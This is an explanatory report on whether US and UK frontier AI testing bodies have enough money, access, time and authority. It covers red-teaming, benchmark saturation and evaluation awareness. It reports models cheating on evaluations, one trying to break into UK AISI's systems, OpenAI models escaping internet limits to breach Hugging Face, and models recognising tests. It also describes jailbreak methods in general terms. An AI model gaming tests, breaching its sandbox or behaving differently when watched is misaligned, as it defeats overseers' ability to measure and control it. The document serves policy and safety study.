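# Are existing frontier AI testing institutions enough? The debate among experts

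## Who tests frontier AI models today, and how?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. A handful of companies, most of them American, build these models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. In pre-release testing, testers try to find out what harm a new model could do before the public can use it. They check whether it can help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, what it does when it works for hours without supervision, and how easily users can get around its safety rules. In the United States, this testing depends mostly on voluntary agreements with the companies, and researchers and policy experts disagree over whether that is enough.

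### The testers

The developer's own staff do most of the testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the company ran most of the evaluations in-house. (A system card is the long document a company publishes alongside a new model. Fable and Mythos are the same model, released to everybody with strict safeguards as Fable and to vetted users with looser ones as Mythos.) The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, makes a reasonable case that outside assessment can complement internal safety work but cannot replace it, since internal teams know their own systems best. The obvious problem is that the company is evaluating a product it wants to sell. OpenAI's own *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists "self-confirmation" among the dangers that outside testers guard against.

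The US government tests frontier AI models through CAISI, a small centre inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. CAISI has had three official names, and its initials come from the second, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is several times larger. It began work in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and gives 14 February 2025 as the date it changed its name. It tests models before and after release and shares its findings with the developers, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. Neither body is a regulator, which is typical of such offices. In the interview *Christina Knight on AI Safety Institutes and Testing Frontier AI Models* (Frazier, Knight and Patja, 2025), Knight, a former senior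 policy adviser at the US institute, counted ten government-backed offices of this kind around the world, of which only the EU's AI Office had regulatory powers.

Third-party evaluators are private organisations outside both the company and the state, and they tend to specialise. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) measures how much work a model can do on its own, Apollo Research looks for deception, and SecureBio tests knowledge of biology. When the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, asked OpenAI who had tested its o3 model, the company named the third-party evaluators METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, along with the two government institutes (*Indicator Survey Responses*, 2025).

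### One test, from agreement to release

Testing starts with a contract, which for government institutes is usually a memorandum of understanding that gives them access to a company's major new models before and after release. Private evaluators sign stricter agreements, and OpenAI has published extracts from its own. Under these, testers sign a non-disclosure agreement and must submit any publication to OpenAI for written approval. "Confidential Information" covers whatever a tester produces with an unreleased model, as well as the terms of the contract. One extract lifts the restriction on academic work that uses only the public version of a model. OpenAI says it reviews publications to protect confidentiality and check factual accuracy. It offers to pay all its assessors, though some decline, and the payment never depends on the result.

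A company can also refuse testing. Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release, although it had worked with the institute before. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) cites a Financial Times report with unnamed sources for this.

Next the developer supplies a model, which may not be the finished product. Testers often receive an early checkpoint, a snapshot of the model saved during training. For o3, OpenAI supplied early checkpoints as well as the final candidates for launch. Whether the model's safeguards are on matters more. These include training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests and filters outside the model that block them. Testing with safeguards on measures what an ordinary user could get out of the model, while testing with them off measures what someone who found a way past them could get. Developers therefore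 make "helpful-only" versions, which answer any request, even harmful ones. Companies frequently give CAISI models with reduced or absent safeguards, and OpenAI let the cyber and biology testers of GPT-5 try the model both ways. Some testers can also read the model's written reasoning, which helps them spot a model that underperforms on purpose.

METR had ten business days of access to Mythos 5.1. It ran three tests of its own in that time but relied mainly on information from Anthropic and on what it already knew about earlier models. Anthropic gave METR scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with one staff member.

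The tests of dangerous abilities cover biology, cybersecurity and autonomy. In biology, Anthropic asked outside specialists to work through catastrophic scenarios with a helpful-only version of the model and rate its usefulness from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time. The model also scored 0.58 on an automated virology exam, compared with an average of 0.22 for human experts. In cybersecurity, Anthropic gave the model known crashes in an old version of the Firefox browser, with some of the browser's defences switched off, and 250 attempts to turn them into working attacks. It succeeded 245 times, while Claude Opus 5, another recent Anthropic model, succeeded 131 times. METR did the outside testing of autonomy. It found the model very strong on tasks with a clear score to improve and below expert level on tasks that call for judgement.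 METR concluded that the model probably could not, by itself, fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

None of these numbers is enough to establish whether a model is safe to release. Mythos 5.1 beat the human experts' average on the virology exam by a wide margin, but Anthropic still judged, "with some uncertainty", that it could not replace the rare specialists needed to make a new kind of weapon. The company based this on weaknesses its red-teamers had described, such as poor strategic judgement and a shortage of new ideas. Anthropic may well be right, but deciding what the scores mean for safety takes judgement, and the developer makes that decision. METR added that it had not set out to verify whether the model stayed within any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

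Testers also attack a model's safeguards, a practice called red teaming. Knight described two stages to Frazier and colleagues. Testers first probe widely, with tricks such as wrapping a request in fiction, switching languages or leading up to the harmful question over a long conversation, and then concentrate on the weaknesses they find. A trick that works is called a jailbreak, and one that works across many different requests is a universal jailbreak. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that UK AISI found a universal jailbreak in OpenAI's GPT-5.5. UK AISI used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a tool that applied the jailbreak repeatedly, and the tool drew forbidden answers across the malicious cyber requests that OpenAI had supplied for the test.

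OpenAI later reported that it had fixed the problem and that its own external red-teamers had confirmed the fix, but UK AISI could not check the final configuration. The news site Transformer objected in *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) that the public had only the company's word that the fix worked. The objection is fair, but the missing check does not show that the fix failed.

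Testers' findings go to the developer, while the public sees only the summary in the system card and the tester's own report, if that has passed the company's review. METR's statement on Mythos 5.1 mentions another source of information that METR could not disclose. In January 2026 a member of parliament asked whether UK AISI had seen the latest models from four American companies before release, and the minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government does not give a running commentary on such things (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). CAISI's assessments stopped appearing in June 2026. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI. Outsiders cannot tell whether CAISI found no vulnerabilities or reported them privately.

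After testing, the company decides whether to release the model. Anthropic considers outside testers' findings in its launch decisions, but they do not bind the company. Developers do sometimes limit a release themselves. In April 2026, Anthropic decided against general release of Claude Mythos Preview because of the large jump in its abilities, and gave it only to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Neither CAISI nor UK AISI could have ordered that restriction. The US government has intervened by other means. The Commerce Department used export controls to block Mythos and Fable for a time in 2026, and the administration delayed GPT-5.6 before approving it. Transformer reports that CAISI, the office with the technical staff, was only peripherally involved in either decision.

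### CAISI under three names

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in early November 2023, days after an executive order on AI and around the time of the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England. According to Knight, the order did not directly mention an institute, though the institute grew out of it. Staff began to arrive after the institute was formally established in February 2024. Their early work focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and the use of AI models to develop further AI models.

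In August 2024 the U.S. AI Safety Institute signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* promised the two companies feedback on possible safety improvements, in close collaboration with the British institute.

The Trump administration kept the institute but changed its purpose. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," he said in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). Under its new mandate, CAISI was to make voluntary agreements with developers and concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. AI that helps to build AI is not on that list, although "such as" leaves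 room for it. The mandate also added work on foreign models, including a search for hidden backdoors. CAISI, which tests companies' products, was also to guard American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments.

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit its new mandate. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and specialists from other agencies can take part. Later that month the Commerce Department removed the section on the three agreements from its website without explanation, Transformer reported.

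On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump told a gathering of technology executives that the government would officially rename artificial intelligence "superintelligence", according to IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). Federal agencies adopted the term, which some experts call more aspirational than accurate, according to Terrill's *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (2026). CAISI took its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its duties, as listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, match Lutnick's 2025 list nearly word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

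### What "enough" could mean

People who argue over whether these institutions are enough often have different failings in mind. The simplest is a lack of resources. CAISI's regular budget is about $10 million a year, but the shortage goes beyond CAISI. OpenAI ran an experiment to find out how dangerous its downloadable model gpt-oss could become if somebody retrained it for harm. It asked outsiders only to review the experiment, because few organisations outside the major companies have the infrastructure to repeat it.

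Developers decide how much access and time evaluators get, regardless of the evaluators' funding. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) sets a demanding standard, under which evaluators should see what the company's own risk staff see and a company that refuses a request should give its reasons. Ten days of remote access to a model falls far short of this standard.

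Even a tester with plenty of both can get the wrong answer, so tests must also be valid, meaning that their results support the claims people draw from them. METR estimates how long a task a model can complete, measured by the hours a skilled person would need. In an example OpenAI gives, METR's first figure for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that some of the successes came from exploiting flaws in the tests, and without those the figure fell to about 6 hours.

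Testing meets the standard of coverage if it reaches every stage at which a model can do harm. Developers use new models internally, often before release, and testing a model through an outside interface reveals little about that use. In the summer of 2026, during internal testing, OpenAI models got around limits on internet access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

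A tester may depend on the company whose models it tests, for pay or for permission to publish, and it may also depend on politicians. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026).

The remaining standard is authority, the power to make someone act on a test result. In the United States, according to Transformer, nobody in the federal government or at the companies is legally required to listen to CAISI.

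Funding, authority and the accuracy of tests are separate problems, and fixing one can leave the others unsolved. Tripling CAISI's budget would not give it any authority. Giving an agency the power to block models would be dangerous if its tests were inaccurate, because it would block harmless models and allow harmful ones.

### Three positions

Some, most prominently Trump, hold that the present arrangements suffice, or at least should stay voluntary. Asked about guardrails in September 2026, Trump spoke of "tremendous self-regulation" and said the Justice Department and the FBI could deal with wrongdoing. A voluntary safety accord with the leading companies took the same approach. According to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*, Narayan has also defended Britain's voluntary system, though with less conviction, since he declined to rule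 out legislation. Supporting voluntary testing doesn't require believing that current tests are adequate, because one can think them inadequate and still expect a legal mandate to make them worse, for instance by freezing today's methods into law.

The second view is that the government has the right institutions but has left them too weak. Transformer argues that CAISI has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington but lacks "money, authority and influence". The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill before Congress, would write CAISI's existing duties into law and modestly raise its funding. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expects the bill to let CAISI do what it does now "maybe a little bit better". OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, so the companies' critics are not the only ones who want stronger government testing.

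The third camp wants a different kind of institution. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes auditors who would have deep, secure access to non-public information and would check a company's practices and safety claims, as well as its systems, against standards. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) goes further and envisages regulators who could eventually use independent tests to decide whether to authorise a high-risk model. If the tests did not show that the model was acceptably safe, the regulators could demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further training.

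The camps overlap more than this suggests. Charnock and colleagues want the existing kind of evaluator to work continuously inside the companies' offices, with access like an employee's. The draft Great American AI Act would combine the second and third positions by moving CAISI out of NIST and having it license private auditors, known as independent verification organisations. It would require frontier companies to have an auditor but not to follow the auditor's advice.

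It is hard to say how many experts are in each camp. The best-known survey, by Jonas Schuett and colleagues, dates from 2023, before either government institute existed. Of 51 respondents from AI companies, universities and civil society, 98 per cent agreed that developers should commission outside audits before deploying powerful models. This agreement on the principle is weak evidence of where experts stand in today's dispute, which is about who should do the testing, what access they should have, and what should follow from a bad result. The Future of Life Institute later sent companies a questionnaire about their practices, which is useful but doesn't measure expert opinion.

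## Do the testers have enough money, staff, access and time?

Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, out of roughly $1.85 billion for NIST as a whole. NIST could spend less than that on CAISI, according to the wording of the statement that accompanied the spending law, which Federal Budget IQ quoted. CAISI also had a $10 million loan from the federal Technology Modernization Fund for fiscal years 2025 and 2026. Adding half of the loan to the appropriation gives about $15 million for 2026. The fiscal year ends on 30 September, and unless the loan has been renewed, CAISI then goes back to about $10 million.

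### Pricing a bigger CAISI

In May 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated what it would cost CAISI to do everything the Trump administration had asked of it. IFP took the tasks from the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan and from Lutnick's announcement of the renamed centre, sorted them into four workstreams, and priced the staff and other resources they would need. It estimated $26 million a year for a "limited" CAISI and $84 million for an "equipped" one.

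IFP thinks $26 million would let CAISI run its core tests on new American and foreign models, covering cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, hidden backdoors and Chinese propaganda. CAISI could also write baseline standards and meet outsiders twice a year. With $84 million, it would run many more tests, more often. It would also study foreign AI projects with the intelligence agencies and help set up a centre where banks and utilities could warn each other of AI-enabled attacks.

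The equipped version breaks down as follows.

| Part of the budget | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Bringing AI expertise into government | $3.5m |
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6m |
| Monitoring AI progress and running evaluations | $13.7m |
| Sharing findings, shaping international standards, working with industry | $10.2m |
| **Subtotal, four workstreams** | **$52.0m** |
| Leadership and support staff | about $12.7m |
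| Other overhead | about $6.5m |
| Contracts and grants | about $7.1m |
| Compute | about $5.7m |
| **Total** | **$84m** |

The four workstream figures and the total are from IFP's text. The rows in between were calculated by working backwards with its percentages, assuming that the workstream figures are all staff costs. IFP adds 10 per cent to staff costs for other overhead, then takes 10 per cent of the result for contracts and grants and 8 per cent for compute, the processing power needed to run models. The remainder must pay for leadership and support staff.

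The leftover $12.7 million is a little too large. IFP says it assumed one support worker for every six to ten technical staff, but that sum would pay for about one for every four. IFP's stated ratios give a total of between $74 million and $79 million. IFP does write "up to $84M" and has put its full workings in a public spreadsheet, but the estimate is too imprecise to state more exactly than "about $80 million".

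The assumption about pay affects the estimate most. IFP prices every employee at $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington, and multiplies by 1.8 to get a total cost of about $350,000 each. The multiplier comes from NIST's accounts, where internal running costs were 1.78 times salaries in 2025. Because every other item is a percentage of staff costs, an error in staff costs changes the total by the same proportion. With a multiplier of 1.4, the same centre would cost about $65 million. The estimate may also count some overhead twice, since NIST's running costs presumably include some of what IFP then adds separately. However, IFP admits that its flat rate is too low for senior researchers, whom CAISI would have to hire under special rules that allow higher pay.

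The compute figure looks less reliable because IFP sets it as a share of payroll, while compute costs depend on how many tests CAISI runs and how long they take. Longer tests on more capable models would raise those costs even if CAISI hired nobody. IFP also expects a suite of tests to last many years before it needs major updates, which would let staff move on to other work. But benchmarks have become too easy for new models much faster than that. If this continues, the $24.6 million for developing tests, the largest single item, will be a permanent expense.

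The $84 million would fund a broad mandate that includes international standards and intelligence work. A government could spend less if it wanted only pre-release tests of American models, but would have to spend more if it wanted CAISI to license private auditors, which IFP did not include in its estimate. IFP wants a bigger CAISI, and it consulted people at evaluation organisations, who have their own reasons to think evaluation needs more money. That doesn't make the estimate wrong, and IFP kept some of the numbers low on purpose. It assigned few people to general capability tests, which it thinks industry already does well, and made conservative assumptions about research on backdoors, where it thinks CAISI could usefully employ many more people.

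IFP also gives a much larger figure of $850 million a year, which is what the United States would spend if its testing centre received the same share of government spending as UK AISI does in Britain. IFP's text doesn't show the calculation, and the result is hard to reproduce. UK AISI's £66 million is about 0.005 per cent of British public spending, which is roughly £1.3 trillion. The same share of US federal spending, roughly $7 trillion, is about $350 million. IFP may have used a narrower British total, for instance one that leaves out pensions and benefits.

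Even a correct version of this calculation would be weak evidence of what CAISI needs, because testing a given model costs about the same in Washington as in London. A country doesn't need four times as many tests just because its government's budget is four times as large. The comparison is better evidence of how much each government cares about the problem.

### What Britain spends

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) received £66 million for 2025/26. Its parent ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), plans to give it £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, though the institute still advertises £66 million a year. DSIT (2025) says the planned funding will "maintain current operations", so Britain isn't planning for growth either, and inflation will reduce what the flat budget can buy. UK AISI also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth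 of public computing facilities, which a comparison of annual budgets leaves out.

Press reports differ on how much more money UK AISI has than CAISI. Transformer puts UK AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's, while an Associated Press story carried by ABC News puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of UK AISI's. Both can be right, because the ratio depends on which budget figures are used. At about $1.33 to the pound, £66 million is $88 million, or 5.9 times CAISI's $15 million with the loan included. The newer British figure of £60 million is $80 million, or eight times CAISI's $10 million appropriation. Since the loan has ended, the second ratio better reflects the current gap.

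The gap in staff is smaller. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report that Malaysia's The Star reprinted, puts UK AISI's staff at roughly 100. Transformer reports that UK AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI. These figures suggest that CAISI has about 30 people, though the number could be somewhat higher because UK AISI counts more than 100 technical staff alone. At IFP's rate, $10 million would also pay for about 30 people, with almost nothing left for compute.

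More money would help with recruitment only up to a point. UK AISI pays staff below the senior leadership up to £145,000 (about $195,000), almost exactly what IFP assumes for CAISI. Many UK AISI researchers turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to work there, and some call the job a "tour of duty". No plausible budget would let either government match those offers, so both depend on people willing to accept much lower pay for a while. CAISI has had trouble keeping staff and has had no permanent leader since its last director resigned after a few months.

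### What Congress has done

An authorisation permits Congress to fund something up to a set amount, while an appropriation supplies the money. Two of the best-known funding figures for CAISI, $20 million and $100 million, are authorisations, so Congress could pass either and still appropriate only $10 million.

The $20 million comes from the AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee approved unanimously in June 2026. It would authorise that sum every year from 2027 to 2032. The bill's sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, called the amount "insufficient". According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), he offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million and then withdrew it. Transformer attributes the withdrawal to a procedural rule that stops such bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the House Appropriations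 Committee, currently $20 million. Obernolte gave a different reason, conceding that nobody could yet know "exactly how much money is required to allow CAISI to do its job" and saying he hoped for a better idea by the time the bill reached the House floor. He also proposed lifting the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" CAISI could hire, but withdrew that too because he didn't know the right number. The draft Great American AI Act, which Obernolte wrote with the Democrat Lori Trahan, would authorise the full $100 million, but they have not introduced it.

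The White House has requested more for CAISI than the House bill would allow. IFP reports the president's request for fiscal year 2027 as $27 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives it as an increase from $11 million to $28 million, which is probably more accurate because Gates and Szakal are NIST's own budget and policy directors. Either amount would pay for IFP's limited version of CAISI but fall far short of paying for the equipped version. IFP notes that the administration drew up the request before Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out. The same request would increase CAISI's budget while cutting NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole from $844 million to $729 million.

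Outside groups have mostly pushed for more money. In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation and 25 other organisations asked House appropriators to increase funding for NIST and CAISI, without naming a sum (*House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding*, 2026). The signatories included IFP, Carnegie Mellon University, the software company Workday and a software trade association. Support for a better-funded CAISI therefore extends well beyond groups that worry about catastrophe, though it is easier for the signatories to agree on this because they would not be paying for the testing themselves.

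Congress hasn't settled the appropriation. The House Appropriations Committee approved its Commerce spending bill by 32 votes to 28 on 13 May, according to its *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026). Gates and Szakal put the bill's funding for NIST's laboratory programmes at $725 million, slightly below even the president's request. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released a set of funding bills on 12 November. Its summary of the Commerce bill, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST but no separate figure for CAISI.

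In the meantime, the government is running on stopgap funding that expires on 11 December, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. House Appropriations Committee chair Tom Cole has proposed extending it to 19 March 2027. His text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), would set full-year budgets for Congress, military construction and veterans, but not for Commerce. If it passes, CAISI could be almost halfway through the fiscal year before it knows its budget.

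The administration could act sooner. IFP estimates that roughly 70 per cent of the account that pays for NIST's laboratories is flexible, and a properly equipped CAISI would need about a tenth of what those laboratories received in 2026. The Commerce Department also has a fund for one-time expenses, typically worth tens of millions of dollars a year. IFP also suggests a NIST foundation through which companies and philanthropists could support CAISI's work. Such a foundation might be a good way to fund talent fellowships, but letting AI companies fund the office that tests their models would be harder to defend.

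### Days, caps and zero-days

A bigger budget doesn't give a tester more time with a model. In the summer of 2026, some testers told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*) that they were getting far less time before a release than they used to, in some cases days instead of weeks. Axios doesn't say how many testers complained or which models they meant, so it's hard to tell how widespread the change is. METR's ten business days with Mythos 5.1 would be one of the better cases.

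Testers also complained about their connection to the model. A company often gives several outside groups one shared link and caps the number of requests they can send. The testers quickly reach the cap and can't finish large evaluations before the release date.

This matters because some of the most revealing tests need many requests. The Star describes four UK AISI experts trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused when they asked it directly. They then used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. A tester who reaches a usage cap after a few hundred prompts might report that the safeguards worked.

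Building the tests is also expensive. Chris Canal, who runs EquiStamp, a company that evaluates models for others, told Axios that somebody had asked EquiStamp for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which a model must find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. Canal said that to do this responsibly, EquiStamp would have to buy information about zero-days, flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about. A single one can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the Russian and North Korean governments bid up the price. At those rates, a test with 20 zero-days would cost $1 million to $2 million, a tenth to a fifth of CAISI's appropriation. One frontier company dismissed the problem, telling Canal that its model could search the open internet for new vulnerabilities.

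Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, thinks these shortages all arise because companies can choose whether to let outsiders test their private models, so evaluators have to avoid annoying them. He described the lack of time, the restricted connections and the cost of benchmarks as "downstream of this problem".

Chan is probably right about time and connections. The developer decides when to hand over a model, when to release it and how many requests to allow. Raising a usage cap would use some of the company's computing power but no public money. Britain's experience also supports Chan's view. In April 2026 UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get Claude Mythos Preview for safety testing, and it published findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. Later that year Anthropic reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1 from it before release, although UK AISI's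 funding and skills hadn't fallen sharply in between. Funding let UK AISI work quickly once it had Mythos Preview, but Anthropic controlled its access to both models.

UK AISI may also have less information than it needs. The Star reports that the institute's researchers don't learn how companies train and build their top models, but the institute says it has "privileged access to their development approaches". Perhaps companies describe their general methods but withhold the details. Either way, UK AISI, the best-funded public tester, depends on what companies choose to tell it.

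Chan's explanation fits the cost of benchmarks less well. Rival governments would keep bidding for zero-days (software flaws unknown to the developer) even if the law gave every evaluator full access. Companies could pay for the flaws or share ones that their own models had found, so their attitude makes some difference, but money would mostly solve this problem. Testing windows are short partly because the system is voluntary, but also because companies are racing each other to release. A law that gave evaluators a right to test but set no minimum period could leave them with the same few days.

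### Is money even the main problem?

Transformer argues that raising CAISI's budget, even to British levels, might not give it the authority to do its job. Its best evidence is the government's decision to block Mythos and Fable. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and its director at the time, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do, but the evaluations appear to have had little effect on the decision. With 200 staff, CAISI might have produced a better evaluation, but the same people might still have disregarded it.

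CAISI's output is also evidence that a lack of money has not crippled it. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, which is a lot for about 30 people, on a budget that was always far smaller than Britain's. The quality of those evaluations is less clear, because a quick run of an existing benchmark would count the same as a long attempt to break a model's safeguards.

But legal authority can't fully explain influence, because UK AISI lacks it too, and Transformer still credits the British institute with more influence across government than CAISI. UK AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre and contributes to the work of regulators, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. Its budget may have helped it gain that influence by funding research that officials wanted to read. Talent alone evidently isn't enough, since CAISI also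 has respected researchers, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI.

Extra money would help CAISI more with open-weight models than with unreleased American ones. Anyone can download an open-weight model, including most of the leading Chinese ones, so CAISI can examine it for as long as it likes without a company's permission. Staff and compute are the main limits on that work, and the $16 million or $17 million increase in the president's request would make an immediate difference. To test an unreleased American model, CAISI would still have to wait for the developer to send it, even if it spent the whole $84 million.

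## Can tests before release show what a model will do?

Even if CAISI had $84 million a year and every developer sent its models on time, it would have to work out from a few weeks of tests what a model can do and how it will behave once millions of people are using it. Money would make some of those tests much better, but others have problems that nobody yet knows how to solve.

### Why it is hard to show that an ability is missing

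A tester who gets a model to write a working cyberattack has shown that it can, but a tester who fails hasn't ruled it out, because a better prompt or another hundred attempts might have worked.

A tester can calculate part of this uncertainty. If a model refuses a forbidden request 300 times in a row, and the attempts were independent, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the request succeeds less than about 1 per cent of the time. (The rule of thumb is to divide three by the number of attempts.) But if the rate really were 1 per cent, somebody who asked 1,000 times would almost certainly get an answer. The calculation also assumes that attackers will ask in the same way as the tester did, so the 300 refusals are very weak evidence that a cleverer method would fail.

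Evaluators call the work of drawing an ability out of a model elicitation. It includes writing good prompts, giving the model tools such as a web browser, and letting it work for longer. The amount of effort matters a great deal. Around the start of July 2026, UK AISI reported that raising the usual cap on computing power changed how capable AI agents appeared to be, and even how fast the field seemed to be advancing. Earlier that year it had worked with Irregular, the security company formerly called Pattern Labs, on the same question in cybersecurity. They concluded that evaluators need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do. (A token is a chunk of text, and the budget limits how much a model can read and write during an attempt.)

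A test score is therefore best read as a lower bound on what the model can do with a given amount of effort. Testers can learn more by running the same test at several compute budgets. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, they haven't found the model's limit. More compute would help, but attackers will have months with a released model and may have tools that didn't exist during testing.

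### Benchmarks that become too easy

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. Once the best models solve nearly all the tasks, the benchmark is saturated, and a model slightly better than its predecessor gets the same score as one that is far better.

This happened quickly to UK AISI's cyber tests. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes how it has built progressively harder tests since 2023 to keep up with the models. By early 2026 it was using simulated computer networks, in which a model has to carry out a long, multi-step attack. Within a few months GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of these simulations. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that a newer version of Claude Mythos then became the first to complete them all. The institute also tracks the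 length of the cyber tasks that models can complete alone. That length had been doubling every few months, then began doubling faster, and recent models beat even the faster trend.

Saturation weakens safety arguments more than it weakens model rankings. When models were weak, a developer could argue that a model which failed an easy version of a dangerous task would surely fail the real one. In 2024 UK AISI published a template for using this kind of "inability" argument to show that a system lacked offensive cyber abilities. The argument no longer works once the model passes the easy version. Passing doesn't prove that the model could do the real task, so the tester needs a harder and more realistic test, which usually costs more and takes longer.

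Tests must also be ready before the models they are meant to assess. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with Anthropic that its November model had not reached the company's higher threshold for biological risk, but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) similarly lists, among other limitations, the possibility that relevant abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

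### Models that cheat

In July 2026, UK AISI reported finding cheating in every one of its cyber capability evaluations. A model cheats when it gets the score without doing the task, for instance by finding a stored answer or exploiting a mistake in the scoring program. Such cheating cut METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 by more than half.

The UK AI Security Institute used an automated monitor to look for cheating, and checked the monitor against examples that people had identified. The monitor may have missed some cases, so the institute treats its counts as lower bounds. In one cyber test, a configuration error had made the task impossible. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert, but did no damage and leaked nothing.

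That run was no use for measuring whether the model could solve the task, but it was excellent evidence of how the model behaves when it can't. A tester who looks only at the final score would record a failure and miss this more important result, so evaluators increasingly read transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model did. UK AISI has released a tool called Transect to help with this. Reading transcripts takes a lot of labour, which a bigger budget would pay for. Cheating is probably the easiest problem in this area to address, as long as the model leaves traces of what it did.

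### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. It matters most for tests of behaviour, where the tester wants to know what the model would do if nobody were checking.

Test environments contain many clues about who runs them. In April 2026, UK AISI described putting the open-source AI agent OpenClaw in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what the agent can reach. The institute had tried to hide identifying details, but OpenClaw still worked out the institute's name, inferred who its human operator was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

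UK AISI later ran an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend, on a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96 per cent of runs, the model considered that it might be in such an evaluation, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. The same report mentions that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading its thoughts.

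The 96 per cent figure comes from a single test, and a model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it. Someone who finds a wallet full of cash in a psychology department might wonder whether it is an experiment and return it anyway. Awareness also does not increase with every new model. In UK AISI's earlier tests, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 raised the subject unprompted less often than Sonnet 4.5 did. But at 96 per cent, UK AISI had hardly any runs in which it could observe how Mythos 5.2 acts when it has not considered that it might be in a test.

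Anthropic's investigators reviewed transcripts of automated behaviour tests using interpretability tools, which read a model's internal state. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports these figures in a critique.

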